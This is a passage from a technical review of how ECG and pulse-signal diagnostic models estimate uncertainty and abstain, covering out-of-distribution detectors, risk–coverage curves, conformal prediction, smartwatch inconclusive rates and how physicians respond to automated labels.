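| Fingertip recordings from a third hospital, 126 patients | 0.93 | 0.94 |

The two networks differ in other ways, so the quality scores may not account for the whole gain. The team therefore removed only the quality scores from *SQUWA*, which lowered its performance, and then replaced them with random numbers, which lowered it further. These tests show that the network uses the scores. The gain was largest on one of the wrist collections and almost absent on the fingertip signals, as expected if movement noise was the main obstacle.

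The weighting formula has two weaknesses. The weights always add up to 1, so if the whole strip is equally bad, every moment gets the same weight and the network still produces a probability. Weighting therefore can't replace an option to decline. And if the quality network gives low scores to the uneven pulses of AF, the second network will discount evidence of AF instead of rejecting it outright. Yan and colleagues don't report quality scores separately for AF and normal rhythm, but they acknowledge that the system can miss AF when artifacts cover the part of the strip that contains it.

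## Detecting unfamiliar inputs and abstaining

A quality check detects noise, so it cannot flag a clean recording of a disease that the diagnostic model has never trained on. Other programs try to recognise any recording that the model should not read. Some learn what the training recordings look like and score how much a new one differs from them. Others use the diagnostic model's outputs to estimate how uncertain its answer is. Once someone sets a threshold for such a score, the model can abstain on every recording whose score exceeds it.

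### Why high confidence is not enough

The cheapest score is the probability that the model already gives. Consider a model that reads one number, the level x of the ST segment in millivolts, and has trained on healthy people near 0 and heart attacks near 0.2. It might learn

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−40(x − 0.1)))

A patient whose ST segment is raised by 0.2 mV gets a 98% probability of a heart attack. If a moving electrode lifts the segment to 1 mV, the probability is practically 100%, although no training recording came near that level. This happens because the formula measures how far a recording lies from the boundary between the two groups, and an implausible recording can lie very far from it.

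Rescaling the probabilities does not help. Developers often correct overconfidence with temperature scaling, which divides a model's scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. They choose the constant so that, for example, answers given with 75% probability are right about 75% of the time. With a constant of 2, the heart attack patient's probability falls from 98% to 88%, but the artifact's stays above 99.99%. The artifact still ranks above the patient, so no threshold on this probability can reject the artifact and keep the patient.

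*Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications* (de Jong, Sburlea and Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) reviews 53 papers, about a third of which use an uncertainty estimate to reject difficult recordings. De Jong and colleagues warn that an ordinary network's probabilities ignore the uncertainty that comes from a lack of training. But they find that these probabilities are often quite good estimates in practice, and they recommend comparing every more elaborate method with them.

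### Ambiguous data and lack of training

Uncertainty has two sources. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data. The same trace can occur in patients with different diagnoses, so even a perfect model would sometimes be wrong. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model, which has not seen enough similar examples to learn the right answer, and it is the only one of the two that more training data reduces.

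De Jong and colleagues apply this distinction to artifacts. A disconnected lead destroys the signal, so it causes aleatoric uncertainty. Baseline drift and mains hum make the right answer harder to learn but not impossible, so they cause epistemic uncertainty. A disease missing from the training data also causes epistemic uncertainty, because a cardiologist who knew the disease could read the trace.

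The two sources of uncertainty seem to call for different responses. If the data are ambiguous, an expert reading the same trace would do no better, and the patient needs a new recording or another test. If the model lacks training, an expert may well find the answer. However, de Jong and colleagues consider it infeasible to choose the response automatically with current methods. Estimates of the two tend to rise and fall together, and when the data are highly ambiguous, the methods cannot detect whether the model also lacks training.

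Preprocessing can also turn epistemic uncertainty into aleatoric uncertainty. A harsh filter reduces epistemic uncertainty by leaving the network less variation to learn, but if it removes a small ST change, more training cannot recover it.

### Scores from a separate detector

Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared six types of detector that train only on acceptable recordings. These recordings included healthy ECGs and ECGs showing diseases that the diagnostic model knew, so the detectors had to find unfamiliar recordings rather than abnormal ones. The team tried 100 random designs of each type, all with at most 512,000 weights so that they would fit on a wearable device's processor.

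Deep SVDD (support vector data description) is a network f that converts a recording x into a list of numbers, which is a point in space. Training moves the points for acceptable recordings as close as possible to a fixed centre c. The score is the squared distance

s(x) = ‖f(x) − c‖²

The network is trained on no unfamiliar recordings, so training does not push them away from the centre. The method relies on them landing elsewhere anyway.

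Four of the detectors try to rebuild the recording and score it by the sum of squared differences between the original and the copy. An autoencoder compresses the recording into fewer numbers and expands it again. A variational autoencoder does the same but also forces the compressed numbers to follow a simple distribution. Masked anomaly detection hides each time step in turn and predicts it from its surroundings, so a recording of 512 time steps takes 512 passes. A diffusion model adds noise to the recording and then removes it, which is meant to replace an abnormal wave with a normal one. All four fail when they rebuild an unfamiliar recording well.

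A normalizing flow computes a likelihood instead. It is a reversible function g that turns recordings into points following a known distribution, such as a bell curve. Since g is reversible, the probability density of the original recording follows exactly:

log p(x) = log p₀(g(x)) + log |det ∂g/∂x|

Here p₀ is the known distribution, and the last term corrects for how much g stretches or squeezes the space around x. The score is −log p(x). A flow can give a high likelihood to a recording whose overall pattern is unfamiliar if neighbouring samples follow each other plausibly, as they do in almost any ECG.

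### Scores from the diagnostic model

The energy score uses the class scores fᵢ(x) that the network computes just before it turns them into probabilities:

E(x) = −T log Σᵢ exp(fᵢ(x)/T)

T is a constant, often 1. Class scores of 10 and 5 give the first class a probability of 99.3%, and so do scores of −5 and −10. With T = 1, the first pair has an energy of about −10 and the second about +5. A high energy means that the recording has little in common with any class, which the probabilities don't show.

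*InsightSleepNet*, a network that stages sleep from the optical pulse signal, uses the energy score to find inputs unlike its training data. *Trustworthy diagnosis of Electrocardiography signals based on out-of-distribution detection* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses it to find heart diseases absent from training, and combines it with ReAct, which cuts off unusually large values inside the network. Adding ReAct makes sense because energy alone would fail on the ST example. If the two class scores there are 20(x − 0.1) and −20(x − 0.1), the energy is about −2 for the heart attack and −18 for the artifact. Lower energy means a more familiar input, so the artifact would look more familiar than the heart attack.

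Other methods compare several predictions for the same recording. One uses dropout, which switches off a random share of a network's units during training. If developers leave dropout on afterwards and run the network 10 to 30 times, its predictions vary. Another uses an ensemble of several networks, often five, trained separately from different random starting weights. The predictions should agree when the training data determine the answer, and may differ otherwise.

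The mutual-information score measures this disagreement. For one label, let p₁ to p_T be the T predicted probabilities and p̄ their average. Then

MI = h(p̄) − (1/T) Σₜ h(pₜ), where h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

The function h is largest, at 0.69, when p is one half, and zero when p is 0 or 1. The first term is the total uncertainty of the average prediction, and the second is the uncertainty of each prediction by itself. A model with several labels adds up their scores.

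| Two predicted probabilities | Total uncertainty | Average uncertainty of each | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 95% and 5% | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| 95% and 95% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |

Only the second row, in which the networks contradict each other, has high mutual information. In the third row, an unfamiliar recording would be accepted if both networks happened to make the same confident mistake. An unreadable recording can produce the first row, because networks trained on such recordings should all assign roughly equal probabilities to the possible answers. Mutual information is then low and doesn't flag the recording. A device that must reject ambiguous recordings needs the total uncertainty too.

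### Withholding one disease at a time

To test the detectors, Ibrahim and colleagues used four of PTB-XL's five broad groups, withholding one disease group at a time. They removed every recording with that label from the training data, even if it also showed a known disease, but kept such recordings in the test data. They computed the AUROC with recordings of the withheld disease as the positive cases.

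They tested noise separately on the Brno quality database, where the positive cases were windows with at least one second in class 3.

The follow-up study by Ibrahim, Meijer and colleagues (2026), *Robust Remote ECG Monitoring under Energy Constraints*, repeated these tests and added dropout and ensembles. The table shows each method's best AUROC from the 2026 study, except for the diffusion model, which has only 2025 results because it was too large for the team's test board.

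| Method | Hypertrophy | Conduction disturbance | ST/T change | Heart attack | Unusable noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| Masked anomaly detection | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| Normalizing flow | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| Autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
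| Diffusion model (2025) | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Dropout | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.71 | – |
| Ensemble | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.69 | – |
| Best detector in 2025 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.99 |

The gap between detecting noise and detecting unfamiliar disease is larger than these numbers may suggest. If the scores of acceptable and unfamiliar recordings follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.99 has to reject 5% of the acceptable recordings to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones. That share rises to about 66% at an AUROC of 0.81 and about 84% at 0.68. At the two lower AUROCs, a hospital could not reliably catch unfamiliar diseases without discarding most of the recordings that the model can read.

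Ibrahim and colleagues offered an explanation in 2025 for why ST/T changes and heart attacks were the hardest to detect. Thickened heart muscle (hypertrophy) or a conduction block also distorts the ST segment and T wave. Recordings with these conditions stay in the training data when ST/T changes are withheld, so the detector learns to treat such distortions as familiar. A recording whose main finding is an ST/T change then resembles many it was trained on.

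In the 2026 results, however, dropout and the ensemble did better on ST/T change than on any other disease, so the difficulty cannot lie in the recordings alone. Both methods respond to disagreement about the remaining diagnoses, which an ST/T change could produce because it resembles several of them. That resemblance would then make it easier for an ensemble to detect but harder for Deep SVDD. Ibrahim and colleagues have not confirmed either mechanism. They also note that they removed every training recording with an ST/T label, so the overlap could come only from distortions that nobody had labelled.

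The comparison between noise and disease is weaker than it looks in the table. The noise recordings came from one lead on people going about their day, the disease recordings came from twelve leads on patients at rest, and the team prepared the two sets differently. The noise class was also extreme, since it included only noise severe enough to make QRS complexes unreliable. The test did not measure whether detectors can separate noise that hides a P wave from noise that does not. The results show that these detectors can recognise a ruined trace, which is useful, but not that every harmful kind of noise is easier to detect than an unfamiliar disease.

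### How much accuracy abstention buys

An AUROC measures how well recordings are ranked, but not how the model's error rate changes as it answers fewer of them. Researchers use a risk–coverage curve to show this. Coverage is the share of recordings that the model answers, and risk is its error rate on those. To draw the curve, a researcher sorts the recordings from most to least certain and computes the error rate on the first one, the first two, and so on. *Selective Prediction Intervals* (2026) traces the idea of trading errors against refusals to Chow in 1970 and the curve to El-Yaniv and Wiener in 2010.

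Suppose a model is wrong on three of ten recordings, and two abstention rules each rank its answers from most to least certain. The wrong answers rank seventh, ninth and tenth under one rule, and first, fifth and eighth under the other.

| Coverage | Risk under the first rule | Risk under the second rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 of 10 (30%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| 80% | 1 of 8 (13%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |
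| 50% | 0 of 5 (0%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| 10% | 0 of 1 (0%) | 1 of 1 (100%) |

Both columns use the same model, but under the second rule its performance falls as it abstains more often. This happens when its most confident answers are wrong, for example when it classifies a diseased heart as healthy.

The average risk over all ten levels of coverage is 0.08 for the first rule and 0.41 for the second. Even a perfect rule, which would place the model's three errors last, would score 0.06. Subtracting that minimum leaves 0.01 and 0.35, which measure the rules separately from the model. Without this correction, an accurate model with a poor abstention rule could look better than a weaker model with a good one.

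The curve shows the effect of each threshold, but the choice among them depends on how bad errors are compared with refusals. If a wrong answer has a penalty of 1 and a refusal has a penalty of c, an answer that is right with probability p has an expected penalty of 1 − p, so the model should decline whenever 1 − p exceeds c. For example, if a refusal is a tenth as bad as an error, the model should decline whenever its answer has less than a 90% chance of being right. This rule works only if the probabilities are accurate, and they often aren't on unfamiliar recordings.

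Accuracy at a single rejection threshold can be misleading. De Jong and colleagues describe an EEG study in which a method for estimating uncertainty raised accuracy by at most one percentage point but rejected up to 15 percentage points more of the recordings. They recommend plotting accuracy over a range of thresholds.

Commercial automated external defibrillators, the devices in public places that treat cardiac arrest with a shock, have the same problem. They usually prompt the rescuer to pause chest compressions while they read the ECG, because compressions at 100 to 120 a minute produce artifacts in the same frequency range as ventricular fibrillation, the chaotic rhythm that a shock can end. *Sensor-Free Shockable Rhythm Classification During CPR Using the Existing ECG Channel* (Lim, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) reports that one commercial program that reads the ECG during compressions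 gives no decision in about 30% of analyses, and its published accuracy covers only the rest. Another prompts for a pause to confirm a suspected shockable rhythm in 27.7% of analyses. Neither program's results are directly comparable with those of a program that always gives a decision during compressions.

Lim and colleagues built a program that abstains when two networks disagree. The first network proposes "shock" or "no shock". A second network, trained on a mix of examples that favours the proposed answer, must then confirm it. They tested the program on recordings from 464 people, adding artifacts they had collected during chest compressions on people whose hearts had no electrical activity. About 29% of the people who did not need a shock had a type of heart rhythm that was missing from the training data.

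With compression artifacts as strong as the ECG, the program left 1.1–1.5% of the recordings undecided. It correctly withheld a shock for 99.2–99.4% of normal rhythms and 95.5–96.2% of other rhythms that do not need one. These rates include undecided recordings. At −3 dB, where the artifact has twice the power of the ECG, the program no longer met the American Heart Association's criteria.

### A filter in front of the classifier

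Ibrahim and colleagues also tested a complete system, with Deep SVDD placed in front of a diagnostic network that reads only the recordings the filter accepts. They again withheld one disease, and this time added recorded electrode motion noise to about 16.5% of the test recordings, matching the share of unusable windows in their Brno test set. The noise lasted 1 to 10 seconds in each.

A decision counted as correct if the system accepted a valid recording and got all four remaining labels right, or if it rejected a recording with the withheld disease or added noise. In 2025 the filter raised the share of correct decisions by up to 21.0 percentage points. In 2026 the gain was 15.0 to 19.4 points, depending on the withheld disease. The table gives the 2026 results at each method's best threshold, with the share of recordings rejected in brackets.

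| Withheld disease | Filter, then classifier | Dropout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypertrophy | 65.0% (22.0%) | 60.1% (28.5%) | 63.0% (26.5%) |
| Conduction disturbance | 65.1% (28.0%) | 60.9% (35.0%) | 63.3% (37.0%) |
| ST/T change | 61.6% (29.5%) | 62.8% (42.5%) | 62.4% (41.5%) |
| Heart attack | 62.6% (35.0%) | 62.5% (47.5%) | 61.6% (40.0%) |

The methods differ by less than five points, and by about one point for ST/T change and heart attack. The filter's clearer advantage is energy, which matters on a battery. Running the small classifier once took about 1.75 millijoules on the test processor. Dropout needed 30 runs, or 52.5 millijoules, for every recording, including those it went on to reject. The filter's average cost is

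E = E_filter + (1 − r) × E_classifier

where r is the share it rejects. With hypertrophy withheld, that comes to about 5.6 + 0.78 × 1.75 = 7.0 millijoules. The filtered system therefore used far less energy than dropout, but about four times as much as the classifier alone. Ibrahim and colleagues did not test methods that estimate uncertainty in a single run, which could be cheaper still.

Much of the gain in correct decisions comes from the scoring rule. About a quarter of PTB-XL's recordings carry a heart attack label. Withholding that group and adding noise to 16.5% of all recordings makes about 37% of the test recordings invalid. A classifier that never rejects a recording gets all of these wrong by definition, so it cannot score above 63% even if it classifies every valid recording correctly. A system that rejected every recording would score 37%.

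The rule also treats a recording as invalid if it has a single second of added noise, so rejecting it counts as a success and classifying it counts as an error, even if the classification is correct.

The score also doesn't show how often the system's diagnoses are right, which a patient or doctor who receives one needs to know. With heart attacks withheld, the system rejected 350 of every 1,000 recordings and made 626 correct decisions. If all 350 rejections were correct, only 276 of the 650 diagnoses were, or 42%. If few of the rejections were correct, the share of correct diagnoses would be much higher.

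Ibrahim and colleagues chose both the detector designs and the best rejection thresholds using test data, which they say makes the results optimistic. The threshold probably matters less than the mix of recordings. Suppose a filter rejects 60% of invalid recordings and a random 20% of valid ones, and the classifier is right on 75% of the valid recordings it reads. With 37% invalid recordings, the filter raises the share of correct decisions from 47% to 60%. With 5% invalid recordings, it lowers that share from 71% to 60%. A threshold that works best on a test set with many invalid recordings could therefore make decisions worse in a clinic that sees few.

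### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers. The set for an AF detector can contain "AF", "not AF", both or neither, and the last two count as abstaining. De Jong and colleagues think clinicians may find such sets easier to use than probabilities.

The method needs a separate calibration set of labelled recordings. For each one, the program computes a score for how poorly the model predicted the true answer, such as 1 minus the probability it gave that answer. With 99 calibration recordings and a target of 90%, the limit is the 90th smallest score. For a new recording, the program scores every possible answer and includes those within the limit.

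If the new recording comes from the same source as the calibration set, its number is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore falls within the limit, and the set contains the true answer, at least 90% of the time. This guarantee holds for any model, though a bad model's sets will be less informative. But it is an average over all recordings from that source, and it no longer holds if the source changes.

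In *Effect of Photoplethysmogram Artifacts on Uncertainty in Atrial Fibrillation Detection*, Sološenko, Vargova and colleagues (2026) tested how artifacts affect prediction sets for atrial fibrillation (AF). They trained two AF detectors on wrist pulse recordings from 34 heart patients in rehabilitation. One is a convolutional network that takes the signal itself as input, and the other is a small network that takes measures of pulse irregularity and a signal-quality index. They then simulated 260,000 pulse signals of 25 seconds each, using the beat timing of real ECGs and adding four kinds of artifact that lasted 4, 8 or 12 seconds. They calibrated the prediction sets on clean signals, with a coverage target of 90%.

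The worst artifact came from the device shifting on the skin. Twelve seconds of it cut the convolutional network's sensitivity from 0.92 to 0.40, yet conformal prediction flagged only 6% of the network's answers as uncertain. Half of the simulated signals showed AF, so the network was wrong on about 38% of all signals. Even if every flagged answer was wrong, about a third of all signals got a wrong answer with no warning.

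The detector that reads pulse irregularity lost less sensitivity (0.31), and 34% of its answers were flagged. Discarding flagged answers removed 36–64% of its false alarms, depending on the artifact, but only 6–12% of the convolutional network's. One reason may be that the irregularity detector's inputs include the quality index, which gives it direct information about the artifact.

The share of flagged answers is a poor measure by itself because it depends on the target and on the range of the model's outputs. With a target of 95%, the order of the two detectors reversed even on clean signals, and 27% of the convolutional network's answers were flagged as uncertain, compared with 2% of the other detector's. The convolutional network never gave AF a probability below 16%, so at a strict target the program could not rule out AF for many healthy signals.

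These results come from simulated signals, and real wrist recordings may behave differently. Still, calibrating on clean signals is an obvious choice for a developer, and the study shows that it gives little protection when the signal is bad.

In EEG, a change of patients alone can break the coverage guarantee. Chatterjee, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Making Conformal Predictors Robust in Healthcare Settings*, sorted EEG segments into six types, including eye movements, other artifacts and three patterns linked to epilepsy or brain injury. They aimed for 80% of the prediction sets to contain the true type, but all four methods fell well short when the calibration and test segments came from different patients.

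With segments from all patients mixed at random, the standard method reached 53%. A variant that sets the limit using only the calibration segments most similar to the new one reached 87%, while the average set grew only from 0.90 to 1.22 answers. The standard method should have reached about 80% on randomly mixed segments, so differences between patients can't explain why it missed. The improvement may reflect a problem in the standard method's setup as much as a strength of the variant.

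### New devices and new patients

A change of device or hospital can make a model less accurate without much increasing its estimated uncertainty. In *Uncertainty Reliability Under Domain Shift*, Moulaeifard, Bench and colleagues (2026) measured this for networks that estimate blood pressure from the optical pulse signal. They trained the networks on recordings made during surgery and tested them on other patients from the same collection and on four outside datasets.

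For each recording, one type of network outputs an estimate μ and a variance σ², and its training penalty is

½ log σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

where y is the true pressure. For a given estimate, the penalty is smallest when σ² equals the average squared error on similar recordings. The network therefore learns how large its errors were on the training data, and it has no direct way to learn how large they will be elsewhere.

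For systolic pressure, the network's average error was 12.8 mmHg on patients from the same collection. It was 51% higher, at 19.3 mmHg, on a dataset of 218 people, many with cardiovascular disease, whose recordings lasted only about two seconds. The network's predicted uncertainty rose by only 15%, from 10.9 to 12.6 mmHg. It was too low even for patients from the same collection, since an average error of 12.8 mmHg corresponds to a standard deviation of about 16 mmHg if errors follow a bell curve. On the outside dataset, the same calculation gives 24 mmHg, about twice the predicted figure.

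An ensemble of five networks responded more strongly. On the same outside dataset, the disagreement between its members rose from 4.0 to 10.7 mmHg, while its average error rose from 12.3 to 16.8 mmHg. De Jong and colleagues also favour ensembles when the data change, partly because ensembles did better than dropout in one comparison on several biosignal tasks. They recommend combining ensembles with a correction of the probabilities.

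Such a correction also helped Moulaeifard and colleagues, although they computed it from patients in the original collection. They scored each method's intervals by adding the width to a penalty for missing the true pressure, so lower scores are better. An ensemble corrected with conformal prediction scored 62 on the original collection, 89 on the two-second recordings and 106 on a large set of hospital recordings. It was the best method they tested on those two outside datasets, but its intervals were still far less reliable there than on the original collection.

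A change of dataset does not always make a model less accurate. Some networks estimated systolic pressure more accurately on a dataset of 40 mostly healthy people in a laboratory than on the original collection.

Jabareen (2026), in *From clinic to couch*, found that uncertainty from dropout rose consistently when a network read a type of ECG that was underrepresented in its training, such as recordings that patients make at home. A hospital can use such a rise to detect that its recordings have changed, even if the estimate is too small to correct individual answers. It can then train the network on the new kind of recording. Increasing the share of home ECGs in Jabareen's training data raised accuracy on 1,000 home recordings from 91.7% to 94.8%, with no recordings rejected.

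## Clinician review of what the model cannot read

When a device abstains, someone has to decide whether the patient should make a new recording or a clinician should read the existing one. Consumer devices often give the same inconclusive result in both situations, but experts can interpret most of these recordings.

### Inconclusive to the device, readable to an expert

*Accuracy and interpretability of smartwatch electrocardiogram for early detection of atrial fibrillation* (Iqhrammullah, Abdullah and colleagues, 2025) pooled 18 studies. The watches' algorithms could not classify 15% of the recordings, or 17% excluding one outlying study. Trained readers could not interpret 5%, or 3% excluding a different outlier. If the algorithms also failed on every recording the readers could not interpret, experts could read between two thirds and four fifths of the recordings the algorithms could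 not classify. These rates varied widely between studies, and most of the patients had known or suspected heart disease, so results may differ for young and healthy wearers.

Some recordings are inconclusive because the heart rate falls outside fixed limits. Iqhrammullah and colleagues report that the Apple Watch gives no AF result below 50 or above 150 beats a minute, Samsung's algorithm below 50 or above 120, and the Withings ScanWatch below 50 or above 100. AF often makes the heart race, so an upper limit excludes many of the people the feature is meant to find. These limits can't fully explain the inconclusive results, because Apple's range is the widest, yet 20% of its recordings were inconclusive, against 16% for Withings. The team suspects that Apple's algorithm is more sensitive to muscle and movement artifacts.

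*Atrial Fibrillation and Atrial Flutter Detection Using Deep Learning* (Kraft and Rumm, 2025) summarizes several device studies. In one, a Withings watch could not read 14% of recordings, and cardiologists could not read 4.1%. Another compared five devices on 201 patients and found that 17% to 26% of recordings were inconclusive, depending on the device.

An early study of the Kardia Band, a watch strap with a built-in ECG electrode, included 100 patients due for cardioversion, a treatment that restores a normal rhythm. Researchers took a 12-lead ECG and a strap recording at the same time, before and after treatment. The algorithm could not interpret 57 of the 169 strap recordings. According to The Skeptical Cardiologist's *Update On The Kardia Band Apple Watch Accessory* (2018), the causes were short recordings, low P waves and baseline artifacts. Of these, only baseline artifacts are noise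 in the usual sense.

Electrophysiologists, who are cardiologists specializing in heart rhythm, then read the strap recordings. DAIC (2018), a cardiology trade magazine, reports that the researchers had removed identifying information and shuffled the recordings. On the 57 recordings that the algorithm could not classify, the electrophysiologists' sensitivity for AF was 100% and their specificity was 80%. Their agreement with the 12-lead ECG (kappa 0.74) was almost as good as the algorithm's on the recordings it did classify (0.77). Expert reading recovers diagnoses but also adds false ones, since a specificity of 80% means that the electrophysiologists saw AF in one of every five recordings without it.

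Patients who know how to record produce few unreadable traces. In *WATCHinTIME*, an Italian study of people with palpitations, 59 smartwatch owners received about 15 minutes of training (Gibiino, Boccadoro and colleagues, 2026, *A Prospective Real-World Study Evaluating the Feasibility and Diagnostic Yield*). They were asked to sit down, rest the forearm on something stable and record for 30 seconds when symptoms began. Over three months, 31 of them sent 77 recordings, and two electrophysiologists could read 73. Movement or incomplete contact spoiled the other four.

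Of the 73 readable recordings, 57 showed an arrhythmia, but only 16 showed AF. The other 41 showed atrial flutter, extra beats, fast rhythms that start above the ventricles or a mild conduction block. A watch that can report only "AF" or "normal rhythm" cannot label these correctly. The participants were unusually well suited to watch recordings, because they already owned a watch and the team had excluded people with pacemakers, bundle branch block or severe tremor.

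### Fast hearts and patients with symptoms

A trial in London followed patients after catheter ablation, a procedure that destroys small areas of heart tissue to stop AF from recurring. Ahluwalia, Abbass and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-Led Smartwatch ECG Follow-Up Strategy After AF Ablation*, asked 85 patients to record an ECG with an Apple Watch every day for a year and whenever they had symptoms. Patients could send recordings to the team, and two electrophysiologists read the first 1,093 without seeing the watch's label.

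| Watch's label | Recordings | Experts' reading |
|---|---|---|
| AF | 475 | 96% AF |
| Normal rhythm | 276 | 95% normal rhythm |
| High heart rate | 119 | 57% AF, 6% another fast atrial rhythm |
| Inconclusive, low heart rate or poor recording | 223 | about 49% AF |

The watch left 342 recordings (31.3%) unclassified, and experts found AF in 52% of them, or about 178. It correctly labelled about 456 recordings as AF and labelled at most 14 AF recordings as normal, so more than a quarter of all AF recordings were unclassified. The watch's sensitivity was at least 97% if the unclassified recordings are excluded and about 71% if they are counted as misses.

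Patients chose which recordings to send, and they favoured those that the watch had labelled as AF, fast or inconclusive. The 31.3% figure therefore overstates how often the watch fails. The trial's other counts imply that patients made about 20,000 recordings in total and that the watch left about 13% of them unclassified.

The watch could not classify 34% of the 825 recordings on which patients had noted symptoms, compared with about 12% of the rest. The most common symptom was a racing heart, which can put a recording over the heart-rate limit.

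Patients made another recording on the same day after 88.6% of unclassified results, and the watch classified 1,072 of these repeats. Ahluwalia and colleagues give this as 69.2%, which implies about 1,550 repeats, but they also count 2,371 unclassified recordings with a repeat. A second attempt therefore produced an answer in between 45% and 69% of cases.

### Accuracy with and without the inconclusive results

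Leaving out inconclusive results raises a device's reported sensitivity, just as discarding poor recordings does.

*Wearable Devices for Arrhythmia Detection* (Abdelrazik, Eldesouky et al., 2025) describes a test of a Withings watch whose software sorts recordings into AF, normal rhythm, noise and other arrhythmias. Its sensitivity for AF was 0.770 with all four categories counted and 0.963 when "noise" and "other" results were excluded. The meta-analysis lists a Withings study of the same size with 100 AF patients. Both sensitivities match a split of 77 patients detected, 3 called normal and 20 labelled "noise" or "other", so those 20 account for the whole difference.

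The same review gives full counts for a Samsung watch.

| | Watch said AF | Watch said normal | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people with AF | 88 | 5 | 7 |
| 100 people in normal rhythm | 6 | 81 | 13 |

Counting every unclassified result as an error gives a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 81%. Excluding those results raises both to about 94%. Neither method reflects what happens to patients, because the first treats an inconclusive result as a wrong diagnosis and the second leaves out people who may have AF.

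If a clinic has a clinician read every unclassified recording, a third calculation, which counts AF labels and unclassified results together, is more useful. In this group, 95 of the 100 people with AF would get either an AF label or a clinician's review, as would 19 of the 100 people in normal rhythm. A clinic needs these numbers for planning and can compute them only from a table that lists unclassified results in a separate column.

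### When the reviewer follows the device

Rereading recordings works well in studies where specialists do it, but in ordinary care the first reader is often a family doctor, and the device's answer is printed next to the trace.

Avidan, Weizman and colleagues (2026), in *Primary Care Physicians' Interpretation of Smartwatch ECGs in Atrial Fibrillation*, gave 196 primary care physicians in Israel 40 Apple Watch recordings from hospital patients. Twenty showed AF and 20 showed normal rhythm, and the watch's reading was wrong for ten of each. Each recording came with the watch's reading and a short vignette about a 70-year-old man with palpitations. The physicians could answer AF, normal rhythm, another rhythm, or that they would ask a colleague.

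Physicians identified 74.2% of the AF recordings and 75.2% of the normal ones. When the watch's reading was wrong, their odds of misreading a recording were 32.3 times as high for AF and 16.5 times as high for normal recordings. Paced rhythms multiplied the odds of an error on AF recordings by 4.6, upside-down QRS complexes by 4.2 and artifacts by 1.5. Artifacts had a larger effect on normal recordings, multiplying the odds by 3.5, probably because baseline noise can hide P waves or imitate an irregular rhythm. Physicians who often saw single-lead recordings made fewer errors, but years in practice and confidence made no difference.

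The watch was wrong on half of the AF recordings, and the physicians misread 25.8% of all the AF recordings. Given those rates, an odds ratio of 32.3 implies that the physicians misread roughly 3% of the recordings the watch got right and 49% of those it got wrong. By that estimate, they corrected only about half of the watch's mistakes on AF.

The study can't show how much of this the watch caused, because recordings that misled the algorithm were probably also harder for people to read, and no group of physicians read the recordings without the watch's answer. The team also excluded uninterpretable recordings, so the results don't directly show how family doctors handle a trace that came back as "inconclusive", though such a result at least gives them no wrong rhythm to copy.

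The same habit may appear in hospital records. *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* (Chiu, Sahashi and colleagues, 2025) compared 159,630 automated 12-lead reports from a Los Angeles hospital with the versions that physicians signed. Physicians changed 31.3% of the reports. Those with less than 15 years of experience changed 24.7%, those with 16 to 23 years changed 41.5%, and those with more than 36 years changed 28.4%, so experience does not simply make physicians more critical.

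Physicians often corrected the software on unusual patterns. The term "electronic ventricular pacemaker" appeared in 446 automated reports and 2,036 final ones, and physicians deleted "WPW pattern" from 22 of the roughly 26 reports that contained it. The share of reports they changed fell from 42.2% in 2011–12 to 18.4% in 2023. Better software would explain the fall, but so would physicians' growing trust in it, and the records contain no independent diagnosis that could distinguish between these explanations.

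### Hiding the device's answer

One proposed remedy is to hide the automated reading from the reviewer. Researchers routinely do this to get an independent reference label, as in the London trial, rather than to measure how hiding the reading affects reviewers. Neither Avidan and colleagues nor the London team compared readers who saw the automated reading with readers who didn't.

Hiding the label could also do harm, because most labels are right. The physicians in the Israeli study had an error rate of 3% when the label was right and 49% when it was wrong. If they were to misread 15% of AF recordings without a label, showing it would reduce their total errors as long as the watch was wrong on fewer than 26% of the recordings. The watch was wrong on 50% in the study, by design, but on only about 5% of the recordings it classified in the London trial, so a label that hurt the physicians in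 the study could help them in a clinic.

A two-step display might keep most of the benefit. The physician reads the trace and enters an answer, the software then shows its own, and a specialist settles any disagreement. This adds time to every recording, and its advantage is plausible but untested in these studies. A proper test would randomly assign physicians to see the software's answer before entering their own, afterward or never, using recordings on which the software is wrong about as often as it is in practice.

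### An algorithm in place of the technician

Long recordings raise a different problem, because nobody can look at all of the signal. In the United States, technicians usually use software to review two weeks of ECG and send selected strips to a physician. *Artificial intelligence for direct-to-physician reporting of ambulatory electrocardiography* (Johnson, Zadrozniak and colleagues, 2025) tested whether DeepRhythmAI, a group of neural networks from Medicalgorithmics, could replace the technicians.

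The networks analysed recordings from 14,606 patients, lasting 14 days on average, that 167 technicians had already reviewed in ordinary practice. The team selected 5,235 strips of 34 seconds from them, including 2,236 in which the networks, the technicians or both had identified a critical arrhythmia. Seventeen panels of three physicians labelled the strips beat by beat without knowing what the networks or technicians had found.

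| Critical arrhythmias | DeepRhythmAI | Technicians |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 98.6% | 80.3% |
| Missed diagnoses per 1,000 patients | 3.2 | 44.3 |
| False alarms per 1,000 days of recording | 12 | 5 |
| Share of detections that were right | 71.3% | 82.7% |
| The same, for ventricular tachycardia of 10 seconds or more | 27.2% | 67.7% |

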